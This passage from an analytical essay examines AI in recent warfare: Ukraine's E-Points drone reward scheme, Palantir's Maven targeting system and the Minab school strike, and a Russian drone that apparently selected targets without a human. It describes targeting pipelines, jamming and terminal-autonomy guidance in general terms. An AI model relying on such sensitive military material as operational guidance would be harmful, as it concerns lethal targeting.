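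Officials also tend to raise the points for a target when it is becoming more common. Andrii Hrytseniuk, who heads Brave1, told The Washington Post that the autumn 2025 increase "was dictated by the battlefield itself", because the Russians had pulled their equipment back and begun to send small groups of infantry forward. Drones would probably have killed more infantry after that even if the points had stayed the same. To separate the effect of the points from that of the change in Russian tactics, researchers would have to compare units that depend heavily on points with similar units on the same stretch of front that don't.

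Soldiers' remarks suggest that the points have a modest effect. Serhii, of the 10th Separate Mechanized Brigade, told the National Security Journal that the points had "further motivated pilots to strike various types of targets". A drone commander interviewed in *Kyiv's E-Points Drone Marketplace* (Jacoby, 2025) gave the scheme some of the credit for his unit's results. It is too early to know whether the fivefold reward for jet-powered drones, announced on 4 December 2026, will have any effect.

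### Speed, fairness and the score

Defenders see the scheme mainly as a better way to supply an army. Hrytseniuk sums it up as "The more you destroy, the more you receive." Units pick equipment that suits their crews and their part of the front, and those that use drones well get more of them without waiting for headquarters to notice.

In 2025, delivery was often slower than this suggests. Captain Oksana Rubanyak, who commands a company of drone crews, told Shevko that her unit had been waiting since January for drones it had earned, and that six-month waits demoralise troops. Denys, a pilot, compared the scheme to football's Premier League, because a unit needs drones to earn the points that buy drones, and new units rarely catch up with rich ones. Units in quiet sectors also earn few points, even though the Russians may attack there the following month.

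Some units also kept intelligence from their neighbours or moved drones from quiet sectors to busy ones, which left positions exposed. Colonel Yuriy Fedorenko, who commands the Achilles drone regiment, blames a minority of selfish commanders. He describes a joint action with another brigade after which each commander insisted that the other take the points for a disputed vehicle. His example shows that officers can resist the incentive, though it may still do harm. The scheme's managers later gave reconnaissance units points for marking a target on a map for someone else to hit, which they call "Uber targeting". This change suggests they thought the design was partly at fault.

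Critics also think the point values have been wrong. Oleksandr Karpiuk, a drone pilot and officer, complained in June 2025 that killing a skilled drone operator earned 3.2 points, while killing an infantryman earned 12. "We're rewarding the elimination of cannon fodder," he said, while air defence systems that shoot down Ukraine's most expensive drones went unhunted. By November an operator was worth 25 points. Al-Majdalani (2026), in *Gamified War in Ukraine*, sees a deeper problem in Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. He warns that crews may send several drones after a target that another team is already attacking, or neglect work that earns nothing. His essay is an argument and does not count such cases, but the crews who chased vehicles past advancing infantry are a good example of this problem.

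Another objection is that the points turn killing into a game. In August 2026 Sir Rich Knighton, the head of Britain's armed forces, wrote about a visit to Ukraine for the journal Heywood Quarterly. According to Parker's Times report on the article, *UK defence chief goes close to Ukraine ‘kill zone’* (2026), assessors at a secret headquarters of the Unmanned Systems Forces checked each recorded attack, and a large screen showed how many Russians the unit had killed that day, week and month. The total rose by eight in the two hours Knighton was there. He wrote that crews spend their points on a website "with the look and feel of any other online store", and that this gamification made him uncomfortable. The Russian news site Lenta.ru put the remark in its headline, *Глава британской армии заявил о геймификации убийств в ВСУ* (2026), but also reported that Knighton offered the scheme as an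 example of how technology is changing war.

Knighton's unease deserves some weight because he has no obvious reason to embarrass an ally, but he was a visitor. The soldiers Shevko quotes complain about late deliveries, missing videos and bad prices, and none of them objects to the counting itself. An essay from the Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences suggests that points may even give units "a sense of agency and control over their situation", because they choose their own equipment, but also says that points make lower levels more willing to carry out commanders' decisions. The same crew might feel more in control while doing more of what headquarters wants.

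Seeman's self-estrangement, which means working only for rewards outside the work, fits the points scheme only partly, because the main reward is more drones, which crews need to stay alive and hold the line. Cash fits Seeman's idea better. Maksym Bohachuk, a drone battalion commander, said in ArmyInform's *There are rewards in E-Points and monetary ones* (2026) that operators also regularly receive money for destroyed equipment.

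### Command from a wall of screens

Near Pokrovsk in December 2024, a duty officer with the call sign Pip told an NPR reporter that he watched 16 to 18 live drone feeds at once. Michigan Public's *Inside a secret Ukrainian drone command post* describes a house with blacked-out windows where pilots check in by radio and Pip's team helps them find targets and coordinate with infantry in the trenches. When Russian soldiers approach, the infantry fire machine guns, the Russians lie down and stop watching the sky, and the drones kill them. Knighton found a similar arrangement in 2026 at the 425th Assault Regiment, whose officers followed the battle for the city from half a dozen rooms full of screens, some showing pictures intercepted from Russian drones.

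Infantry in a trench can see very little, so someone watching a drone feed who can warn them about a group behind the next tree line probably gives them more control over what happens to them. But the same feed lets a senior officer make decisions that soldiers on the ground used to make. Roger McDermott, a specialist in Russian military thought, warns in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point that a brigade commander can now watch events that only a company or platoon commander would once have seen, and can send instructions almost at once. He calls the result "technologically enabled micromanagement". It would undo mission command, which lets subordinates decide how to carry out their orders.

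McDermott draws mainly on Aleksandr Svechin, who commanded a Russian regiment in the First World War. In August 1915, headquarters ordered Svechin to stay forward and protect a neighbouring corps. The order arrived hours after he had begun to withdraw, and his division then rebuked him for disobeying it. When Svechin confronted the division's commander, he learned that the commander approved of the withdrawal and had issued the rebuke largely to protect the headquarters in its dealings with the neighbouring corps.

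A live feed would have solved half of Svechin's problem, since the division would have seen the regiment moving. McDermott answers that an icon on a screen can show where a company is, but not whether its leader has slept in two days or whether the soldiers trust their replacements. The Uruzgan strike supports him, because a colonel watching the video thought the vehicles were closing in when they were driving away. But McDermott gives no example from Ukraine of an officer who intervened from a screen and got it wrong, so he warns of the danger without showing that it has occurred there.

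Attention also limits how much one person can micromanage. If Pip divides his time equally among sixteen feeds, each gets between three and four seconds of every minute. He can notice a soldier crossing a field, but he can hardly direct sixteen battles at once. Tight control from above becomes more likely when a senior officer keeps watching one feed, and the soldiers on that feed have less freedom than those on the others.

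NPR did not interview any of the infantry whom Pip's team supports. Novaya Gazeta Europe (2025) describes a "two-part army", in which some soldiers hold the ground and hide from drones while others fly them. According to dev.ua's *The Ministry of Defense will expand the "E-points" program* (2026), only drone units received points at first, and in early 2026 the ministry was planning to include front-line infantry later. If the scheme isolates anyone, it is more likely to isolate the infantry, whose work rarely appears in a video that earns points, than the drone pilots who have a place in the rankings.

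### Drones behind the assault troops

Maksym Bakulin, a press officer for Ukraine's 14th National Guard Brigade, says that Russian commanders on the Pokrovsk front use drones to drive their infantry into assaults, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russian troops use drones as shepherds for infantry on Pokrovsk front* (October 2025). By his account, drones drop packages to the soldiers, and the operators watch whether the men reach the packages and in what condition. A soldier who reports a wound still has to advance, because "words are not trusted". In one intercepted exchange, a soldier says he is wounded and is told not to talk about it and to go forward.

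Bakulin speaks for the opposing army, which benefits if people think Russian soldiers are herded to their deaths. The published exchange is a few words long and has no date or unit attached. Dropping packages is also an ordinary way to supply infantry who are cut off, so some of the flights he describes may have been meant to help them. Accounts from Russian assault troops would be much better evidence, particularly if soldiers from different units independently described the same practice, though prisoners would also have reasons to stress that they were forced.

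If Bakulin is right, drones take away soldiers' long-standing ability to act out of their officers' sight. Officers in earlier wars also sent wounded men forward, but they often couldn't see them, and a man could lie in a shell hole and say he was unable to move. With a camera overhead, an officer can check. This would be powerlessness in Seeman's sense, and the soldiers would actually lose control as well as feel that they had. Bakulin adds that fog and strong wind ground the drones, which would give these soldiers a little of that freedom back.

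### Soldiers and Uber drivers

Software has assigned, measured or rewarded civilians' work for more than a decade, a practice researchers call algorithmic management. In a 2020 review, the management scholars Katherine Kellogg, Melissa Valentine and Angèle Christin found that employers use algorithms to restrict and recommend what workers do, to record and rate them, and to replace or reward them. The Ukrainian scheme records, rates and rewards what soldiers do. The defence ministry also publishes rankings of units by their points.

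Uber's surge pricing is the closest parallel to the points system. When passengers in an area outnumber drivers, the app raises fares there and marks the area on a map, but nobody orders drivers to go. In a 2016 paper based on interviews and online forums, Alex Rosenblat and Luke Stark found that this let Uber steer drivers while describing them as independent. Experienced drivers warned others not to chase the surge, because it might be gone when they arrived. Drone units run a similar risk. A unit that has trained and equipped itself to hunt tanks can find that targeting infantry earns more points the next month, and Al-Majdalani expects such specialised units to be poorly matched to the incentives whenever the rules change.

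Ukraine's points system differs from Uber's surge pricing in who sets the values and who can leave. Uber's software calculates the surge, and a driver who thinks it is wrong has nobody to argue with but can switch off the app. In Ukraine, drone commanders argued with General Syrskyi about the point value of an infantryman, and it went up. The Guardian reports that the cabinet agrees the point values. But a soldier who dislikes them can't leave, and a unit that earns too few points may face the next assault with too few drones.

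Under mission command, a commander might give a drone crew the purpose of keeping Russian infantry away from a trench, and the crew can work out that an armoured vehicle two kilometres away should wait. Point values of 3 for an infantryman and 40 for a tank contain no such purpose. Good crews presumably supply one from their other orders, and Fedorenko says that most units do. But a crew that attacks the infantry because it understands the purpose forgoes points, and it forgoes more the further the values have drifted from what the battle needs. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's terms, the point values can make crews respond to the General Staff's reasons from last month and miss reasons that arise from the current battle.

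In the Ukrainian scheme, people set the point values, check the videos and choose the targets. On the Russian side, if the intercept is genuine, a person told a wounded man over the radio to go forward. Soldiers in either army might say that a machine orders them about, and that could accurately describe how the work feels, but it is a poor description of the chain of command.

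## The Maven Smart System in the 2026 war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. They used the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system that the software company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. Maven can show an officer a specific target and rank the weapons that could hit it, whereas Ukraine's points only make some targets more attractive to a drone crew. On the first morning of the attack, at least one American missile hit a primary school in the town of Minab. More than 150 people died, most of them children.

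Most public information about Maven comes from officials who run it or helped build it. The Pentagon has said little publicly about Minab, so the evidence is mainly anonymous officials' accounts to reporters, satellite images and video. How the pace affected the people who approved the targets is still largely guesswork.

### How a target reaches a commander

Project Maven began in 2017 because American drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Google helped develop software that picked out objects of interest, then withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir became the main contractor. The Maven Smart System grew out of this project. It combines detections from image-recognition models on one map with radar data, intercepted signals, documents and the positions of friendly forces. In 2024 US Central Command's version drew on 179 sources of data, according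 to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS.

A similar description appears in Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, a study of how the US Army developed the system. Together, the two accounts give these steps:

1. Image-recognition models search satellite and drone pictures and put a yellow box around each possible target.
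2. An analyst checks the label on the box and confirms or corrects it.
3. Soldiers filter out anything they may not lawfully attack and decide which of the remaining targets matter most.
4. An algorithm proposes and ranks aircraft or other weapons for the strike, and a user compares them by distance, fuel and time to strike.
5. The request goes up the chain of command for approval.
6. Someone orders the strike, and analysts assess the damage on the same screen.

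People therefore still confirm, choose, approve and order. CSIS writes that Maven makes checking a label "quick and straightforward". That helps when the image shows what the checker needs to know, but a quick look at an image of a building may not reveal who uses it. A target on the map can also come from an existing intelligence database, without any model having detected it.

Maven's earlier models identified objects correctly roughly 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, according to Pentagon figures that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Air Force Times repeated during the war. In bad weather or poor visibility, the models' accuracy fell below 30 per cent. The software has since improved a great deal, but the old figures explain why the designers wanted a person to check each box.

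Palantir later added large language models, which let analysts ask questions in ordinary English, search documents, and look for patterns across thousands of detections. When the war began, the model in use was Anthropic's Claude, which the Pentagon had just ordered its suppliers to drop after a dispute over limits on its use. An anonymous official told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. If the two gains multiply, the process would be fifty times faster, but neither figure comes with an explanation of how it was measured.

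### Twenty people and two thousand

The best-known claim about Maven is that it reduces the number of staff needed for targeting. The 18th Airborne Corps, an Army formation that deploys at short notice, developed the system in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Probasco, a former naval officer at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, writes that the corps matched the performance of the 2003 Iraq invasion's targeting cell, which is widely seen as the most efficient in American history. The corps had roughly 20 people in its cell, while the 2003 cell "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members".

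The original passage supports less than people usually take from it. The corps achieved this in exercises, ranging from simulations to live fire at practice targets, not against an enemy who was hiding or shooting back. Probasco gives no source for the comparison and does not define "performance", which could mean targets per day, the time from detection to attack, or something else. The two numbers may also count different things, since twenty is the size of a cell and two thousand seems to include everyone who supported one. If the corps also relied on people elsewhere to run satellites and maintain software, the true ratio is smaller than a hundred to one.

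Probasco studied how the Army and its contractors had built Maven and did not set out to test it. She interviewed people who had worked on the system and attended one exercise, in June 2023. Kahn and colleagues cite her for a hundredfold cut in the time needed to target accurately, but she compared numbers of staff. Her comparison is good evidence that a much smaller cell can do the job in an exercise, but weak evidence for exactly how much smaller the cell can be.

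Army leaders told Probasco's team that they hoped units would make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" in an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If a cell of twenty people divided those decisions equally among themselves, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

### Thirteen thousand targets

The Americans called their campaign Operation Epic Fury. By 11 March they had hit 5,500 targets, according to a Washington Post article in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The article also cited five people familiar with the matter who said both the American and Israeli militaries were using Maven. On 8 April the White House put the total at more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, as reported in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. The average is about 340 a day, but the pace fell from over 1,000 on the first day to about 290 a day after 11 March.

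CSIS describes the first day as a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. The attackers chose when the war would start and presumably had much of the first day's list ready beforehand, so the 1,000 targets were not necessarily all decided on within those 24 hours. The slower pace of later days may be a better measure of how fast people and software could find new targets.

The official account of the time saved is confusing. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a House subcommittee in *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) that Maven and a companion data platform had compressed targeting timelines "from days into seconds". On the next page he wrote that the time needed to synchronise targeting in the region had fallen "from weeks to hours". The first claim implies a speedup of many thousandfold, the second perhaps a hundredfold. He may have meant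 different steps, such as passing a detection to the next program and coordinating a whole day's strikes. Neither comparison shows how long a person spent looking at a target.

Officials have mostly welcomed the pace. At a Palantir conference in March, Stanley called it "revolutionary" that users could identify and attack a target in one system, instead of moving detections by hand between eight or nine. He told Congress that the approach works and that the question now was how to extend it from about 50,000 users to more than three million. Drew Cukor, a retired Marine colonel and Project Maven's founding director, said that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time assembling data and 3 per cent analysing it.

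Cukor's remark is the best reason to think that Maven could make analysts less alienated. Copying coordinates between screens is dull work, and analysts freed from it could spend their time making judgements they recognise as their own. But a commander can also use the saved hours to process more targets. Cukor and Stanley speak as builders and managers of the system, and neither describes what analysts did with the extra time.

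Claude's role is similarly uncertain. The Decoder, a German technology site, reported that Claude "suggested roughly 1,000 targets on day one". Defense One (2026) describes the chatbot as part of the larger Maven system, and CSIS says the whole system helped strike that many targets. The Decoder probably credits Claude alone with work done by the whole system, including image recognition, databases and people.

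### The school in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school stood beside a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been part of it. Just Security, an American law and policy site, reports that between 2013 and 2016 the building was fenced off, watchtowers were taken down and three public entrances were opened. A sports field was also painted on the asphalt, and the walls were decorated in blue and pink. By February 2026 the school had been online for years, and its civilian use was recognisable in public satellite images.

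On the morning of 28 February, missiles hit the school and a pharmacy next to it. Airwars (2026), a British group that records civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, the vast majority of them children, and at least 95 wounded. Other counts run from 165 to about 180. The missile was a Tomahawk, which neither Iran nor Israel has.

Within two weeks, a preliminary American assessment had found the United States at fault, according to an official who spoke to NPR (Michigan Public, 2026) and two officials quoted in The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026). The Defense Intelligence Agency's data still labelled the school as part of the base, and officers at Central Command reportedly used this data to produce the target coordinates without comparing it with current images. According to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder, an analyst had written a note about changes at the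 site years earlier, but the people preparing the strike missed it, and the systems that held the information were not connected.

CNN reported in July that, according to three sources, senior officials had for reasons of "expediency" ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, although the Pentagon's target-development platform had built-in alerts. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the sources believed this directly contributed to the strike.

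These accounts could all be true. An analyst could have recorded the change in one system while the label in another stayed the same, and officials could then have dismissed a general warning that the label was old. But all of the sources are anonymous, and some may have talked to several outlets. An agency supplied the label and a command used it, so a source from either would have a reason to stress the other's failure.

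The official findings would help to settle this, but the Pentagon has been slow to release them. It gave the inquiry to a general from outside Central Command. Members of Congress say that the general submitted a first version in April and that Central Command then held on to it (Egypt Independent). On 19 May the head of Central Command said that the inquiry was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). In July, lawmakers demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026).

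In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) said the Pentagon meant to withhold the report until after the November elections. On 20 October the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said the inquiry was continuing and its results would come out when the time was right, according to the Russian state agency RIA Novosti. But an American official told the Associated Press that the military had evidence almost immediately that a missile had struck the school site (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

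### AI's part in the strike

| Question | Answer so far | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Did American forces use Maven in the campaign? | Yes | Stanley's statement to Congress |
| Was the building's label out of date? | Almost certainly | Satellite images and anonymous officials |
| Did software warn staff about old data? | Reportedly | Three anonymous sources |
| Did Maven recommend the school or rank it as a target? | Unknown | |
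| Did a language model process the file? | Unknown | |
| How long did anyone spend reviewing it? | Unknown | |

Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* attributes the strike to human error. It points out that reviewers with outdated information, and no older satellite photograph to compare with a current one, would have had little reason to doubt the target. Similar mistakes happened before Maven. In 1999 an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, partly because the databases that should have caught the error still listed the embassy at its former address.

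Others blame the process that Maven serves. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports an analysis that blames old data combined with a highly accelerated, software-supported process, and not the language model. The two views overlap, because people failed to update a label and skipped the recheck while working in a system whose managers valued speed and whose software would pass on a wrong label just as it would a correct one.

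Faster targeting also increases the harm an error can do before anyone notices it. Suppose 1 target file in 500 has a label as badly out of date as the one for Minab. At 100 targets a day, roughly the pace that CSIS implies for the period before Maven, a force would hit one such site every five days on average, and commanders could recheck the remaining files after the first disaster. At 1,000 a day, it would hit two on the first day, probably before anyone at headquarters understood what had happened at either site.

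### Approval at speed

On 16 September 2026, a Democrat and a Republican in Congress hosted a hearing on military AI. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), listed five witnesses from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston, and none representing the Pentagon. The witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-supported decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

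This is expert argument rather than measurement, but the Minab strike supports it. In every published description of Maven, a person approves the target and a person orders the strike. If staff followed those steps at Minab, approval did not stop the mistake, because the approver would have seen the same wrong label. Like the Gaza voice check, the arrangement would fail Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition, because the file did not change when the building became a school.

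The case gives less support to the idea that the final decision was simply too fast. An officer with an hour to decide would probably still have approved the strike using the old file, but might have rejected it in five minutes with a current picture. If CNN's sources are right, time pressure mattered earlier, when officials decided that rechecking would take too long. Spending an hour rechecking each of 1,000 targets would take 125 people one eight-hour shift. That is a lot of work for a cell of twenty but very little for the Pentagon, which had chosen the date of the attack and was targeting a fixed building.

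The witnesses' warning is probably more relevant to targets that move. If a missile launcher will drive off within ten minutes, the officer cannot send the file back for a day's work, and refusing may mean losing the target. The targeting staff did not have that excuse with the school, which had opened years earlier.

### Software that objects

The same technology might also stop people from committing atrocities. Probasco and Jang (2025), in *Military AI*, make this case with the massacre at My Lai in Vietnam on 16 March 1968, when American soldiers killed between 175 and 500 villagers. Hugh Thompson, an Army helicopter pilot, landed several times to help the villagers. He told his crew to shoot any American soldiers who fired on the people he was trying to rescue. Probasco and Jang expect that a drone will be overhead on a future battlefield instead of a pilot like Thompson, and they ask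 whether it could do what he did.

They imagine a drone that recognises unarmed civilians and alerts the troops below. Its role depends on how much discretion it has to weigh one goal against another and on whether people can ignore it. With little discretion, it is a tool, like an alarm clock. It becomes a coach if it can tell a lieutenant that protecting villagers now matters more than taking the village, and he is free to carry on anyway. If nobody can disregard it, it is an enforcer. Between coach and enforcer, the drone might report the lieutenant to headquarters, so he could still ignore it but would face consequences.

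Probasco and Jang say that such a drone is not possible today and that it is unclear whether an enforcer would reduce harm to civilians. They do not recommend giving AI more authority, and they expect a trade-off between preventing a massacre and leaving judgement to the people on the ground.

A much simpler restraint was already available for the Minab strike. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* says that targeting platforms can flag old data and prompt users to check it against newer images, and concludes that using outdated data was a preventable failure. If CNN's sources are right, the alerts, which Probasco and Jang would call "alarm clocks", worked but people overrode them.

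Engineers could make such an alert harder to ignore by blocking any file whose images are more than, say, a year old until a named person has checked a newer image. The software would enforce only this very narrow rule and would not need to understand what a massacre is. The block would delay some strikes on real military targets. Staff in a hurry might tick the box without looking, but the software would at least record who had ticked it.

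Such records provide the stronger of the two arguments for restraint. The cockpit transcript from Uruzgan let investigators and reporters reconstruct what the crew knew, minute by minute, and a targeting system could log every warning and every dismissal. But the institution under suspicion usually owns the logs, so exposing misconduct takes someone outside the chain of command who has access to them. The Army tried to cover up My Lai, and the Pentagon still had not released its findings on Minab almost eight months after the strike.

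There is little sign so far that Maven has restrained anyone. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), which Airwars published in November, examined early use of the system in Somalia and found that civilian harm rose after its introduction. The version in The Intercept, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, adds that there was no evidence of more accurate targeting. The software may not have caused the rise, because the Trump administration also loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia in 2017. Still, the rise counts against the claim that better detection protects civilians regardless of the rules.

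### Fewer people to object

Thompson could intervene at My Lai because the Army had put a person in the air who was not part of the attack. Cutting a targeting staff from 2,000 to 20 removes many people who might play a similar part. Suppose that one in fifty of the people who open a target file would notice a mistake and say so. If 100 people open the file, the chance that at least one objects is

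1 − (49/50)^100 ≈ 87 per cent

If only one person opens it, the chance is 2 per cent.

The calculation exaggerates the loss, because the 2,000 people in 2003 did not all look at every target. Many probably moved data and never saw enough of a file to question it. The calculation also assumes that people notice mistakes independently. If all 100 people read the same outdated label, they will tend to make the same mistake, so having 100 readers instead of one adds little chance of catching it. Many people watched the convoy in Uruzgan, but the doubters never got through to the captain. In a cell of twenty, a doubter can at least speak directly to the person in charge.

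The cut also affects how much thought each target gets. If Cukor's figures are taken literally and Maven now does all the gathering that used to fill 97 per cent of an analyst's time, the Army could keep one analyst in thirty-three and still give each target as much analysis as before. If it kept one in a hundred and the number of targets stayed the same, each target would get about a third as much. Cukor was speaking loosely, and many of the 2,000 were probably not analysts, but a large enough cut can use up all the time that the software saves.

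Objecting may also be harder in a small team. When one of twenty people stops to investigate a file, the cell loses a twentieth of its capacity, and everyone notices. A commander who needs only twenty people can also pick those who rarely raise doubts. Probasco and Jang see signs that leaders in Russia and China might turn to technical systems to avoid relying on junior soldiers whose training or judgement they distrust. A leader could use the same systems to avoid relying on junior soldiers who might refuse.

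Whether a smaller staff is more dangerous therefore depends on which jobs are cut. An army loses few potential objectors if software replaces the people who copied coordinates from one screen to another. A connected system might even have shown the old note about Minab to the officers who planned the strike. But an analyst had to study the site to write that note. If the Army cuts such analysts because the software finds targets faster, it will have fewer people who notice when a military site has become a school.

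## Drones that complete an attack without a human

At Minab, a person still had to order the strike. On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, and apparently nobody could steer it or call it back after launch. The evidence comes from wreckage and from Ukrainian officials and experts, mostly through a New York Times investigation. Philosophers and military researchers have argued for ways to control such drones in advance, but there is hardly any testimony from the people who launch them.

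### Jamming and the last few hundred metres

A pilot usually steers a small attack drone by radio while watching video from its camera. A jammer drowns out these signals with noise on the same frequencies. Defenders tend to put jammers near what they want to protect, and hills and buildings also block the signal as the drone descends. The pilot is therefore most likely to lose the video near the end of the flight, when aim matters most.

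Terminal autonomy means that software flies this last stretch. A program trained on labelled pictures draws a box around anything in the video that resembles a target, such as a lorry. The pilot picks a box, and a second program finds the same object in each new frame and steers towards it. If the link to the pilot fails, the drone keeps flying towards the object. Radio Svoboda's *Знайшов – уразив* (2026) quotes a remark that the pilot may not see a target that the AI detects and marks from a kilometre away.

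A drone that only follows an object picked by its pilot is not an autonomous weapon, because a person selected the target. It becomes one if the software can also select the target. Much the same recognition and tracking programs can do both jobs, so the change may be small. *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026), an interview on the Ukrainian news site LB.ua, mentions the Bumblebee, a drone from former Google chief Eric Schmidt's company Swift Beat. It can pick out a target, lock on and finish the attack with or without a pilot, even under jamming.

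Jamming gives both armies a reason to use such software, but they can also avoid jamming by connecting the pilot to the drone with a thin optical cable. According to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026), cable-guided drones now make up 70 per cent of those used by Ukraine's National Guard, up from about a fifth. The pilot keeps control until impact. But the cable can snag or break, and its length limits the drone's range, so it is less useful for attacks far behind the front.

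There seems to be no public figure for the share of drones that complete attacks without a human. Fuchs (2026), in *KI am Schlachtfeld*, wrote in November that both sides use drones en masse and increasingly fly them with the help of AI. Most of this AI does not yet select targets. In September, УНН's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026) reported that AI helps drones navigate, recognise targets and correct their course, but cannot yet fully replace the operator. McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, thinks a battlefield with hundreds to thousands of fully autonomous drones is plausible within a few years. As of late 2026, drones that lock on to a target chosen by a pilot are widely used, while drones that choose their own targets are still mostly being tested.

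### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

One of those trials led to the deaths on 6 July. *NYT* (2026), by the Russian news outlet Meduza, summarises the investigation that The New York Times published on 24 August. Ukraine says Russia had been testing autonomous drones over Zaporizhzhia since May. On 6 July, cheap Molniya drones came in waves. The one that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, none of which was sending radio signals.

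Experts who examined the wreckage think the attack worked like this:

1. An operator programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station.
2. The drone kept to its course by comparing the view from its camera with stored images of the terrain.
3. Near the station, software looked for objects it had learned to recognise, such as propane tanks, and selected one.

The drone did not reach the tanks. The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, reports that it failed to get round a building near the station and exploded nearby. Gizmodo's *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* says that it hit a wall. The blast killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksiy Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpiy, 48. Moffett (2026), who has written a book on military AI, says in the blog post *Faster, not wiser* that they were running for shelter.

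The strongest evidence that nobody was steering the drones is that they had cameras but no antennas. Cable-guided drones don't need antennas either, so the case also depends on what investigators found inside, an Nvidia minicomputer that costs a few hundred dollars. Its contents were not encrypted, so they could look at the terrain images and at code that, they said, showed what kinds of target the drone had learned to attack.

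All of this comes from the Ukrainian side, which has an interest in publicising Russian attacks on civilians. Ukraine also has some reason not to exaggerate the danger of such weapons, because it is testing its own in occupied Crimea. Reporters saw and photographed the wreckage of two similar drones, but the article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people. The code can show what that drone was able to do, but not what stage of the attack it had reached when it crashed. If it hit the wall before the software had selected a tank, the three people died because of a navigation error rather than the software's target selection.

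### Was it the first?

Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) says experts believe the three deaths were the first that Russia inflicted without a human in the loop. Moffett goes further, calling the strike the first reported use of a lethal autonomous weapon against civilians anywhere.

The usual counterexample to Moffett's claim is Libya. In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that forces allied with the government in Tripoli had used drones against retreating troops in March 2020. The panel said the weapons included the Kargu-2, a Turkish loitering munition that it described as able to attack without a data link to an operator. But it did not establish that a Kargu-2 had selected a target by itself in that battle, or that one had killed anyone. The manufacturer said an operator had to authorise each attack. Because the people under attack were soldiers,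 Libya would not refute Moffett's claim even if the weapon had attacked without human control.

The Patriot system is a better counterexample to broad claims about deaths without a human decision, because by Hawley's account nobody meant to fire the missile that killed Nathan White in 2003. But an operator could in theory have intervened, and the software used rules about flight path, not image recognition. Zaporizhzhia may still be the first well-documented case of an AI-guided drone killing people when nobody could have stopped it.

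Earlier cases could have gone unnoticed, because a drone that explodes leaves little evidence of whether it was autonomous or piloted. In Zaporizhzhia, some of the drones failed to explode and stayed largely intact, and Ukraine had already found wreckage with a camera and a minicomputer but no antenna. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues wrote in *Meaningful Human Command* (April 2026) that it would be hard to point to a successfully deployed fully autonomous weapon. The drone in Zaporizhzhia missed its target, so this case doesn't quite contradict them.

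### Limits set before launch

If nobody can intervene during an attack, people have to exercise any control beforehand. A commander can limit the type of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks, and the International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty to require such limits. Wood thinks these limits can be enough. He borrows a distinction between the "policy loop", in which people write the rules a weapon follows, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out, and he thinks people need to be in the policy loop but not always in the firing loop.

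His main example is a weapon that finds tanks by radar, engine noise and ground vibrations. It can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. A commander who knows this can keep it away from building sites, or send it over farmland only at night, when farmers are unlikely to be using their machines. She can also require several sensors to agree before it attacks, or add a camera where military and civilian vehicles mix. On soft ground, where a tank causes little vibration, she might switch off the ground sensor. She can't stop the weapon in flight, but each of these choices rules out some of the things it could hit.

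A small calculation shows how much the area matters. Suppose a commander sends a drone to find a rocket launcher somewhere in ten square kilometres of farmland. The area also contains 20 civilian lorries that look like launchers, and the software has a 2 per cent chance of mistaking each one. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false match is

1 − 0.98^20 ≈ 33 per cent

A program that is right about 98 lorries in 100 therefore produces a false match on about one mission in three. If the lorries are spread evenly, a smaller area contains fewer of them:

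| Area | Look-alike lorries | Chance of at least one false match |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 km² | 20 | 33% |
| 5 km² | 10 | 18% |
| 2.5 km² | 5 | 10% |
| 1 km² | 2 | 4% |

A longer search also increases the risk. If another 20 lorries drive through the ten square kilometres during a second hour, the drone encounters 40 in total and the risk rises to 55 per cent. A drone with one warhead can hit at most one wrong lorry, and it may find the real launcher first, but limiting the number of attacks doesn't make the software more accurate.

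The commander can only shrink the area if she has a good idea where the launcher is. If she makes it too small, the drone will find nothing, and she will be tempted to draw a bigger one next time. The drone also has to track its own position, which is difficult when the enemy jams satellite navigation. And the 2 per cent figure has to come from tests in similar conditions, against an enemy who is trying to fool the software.

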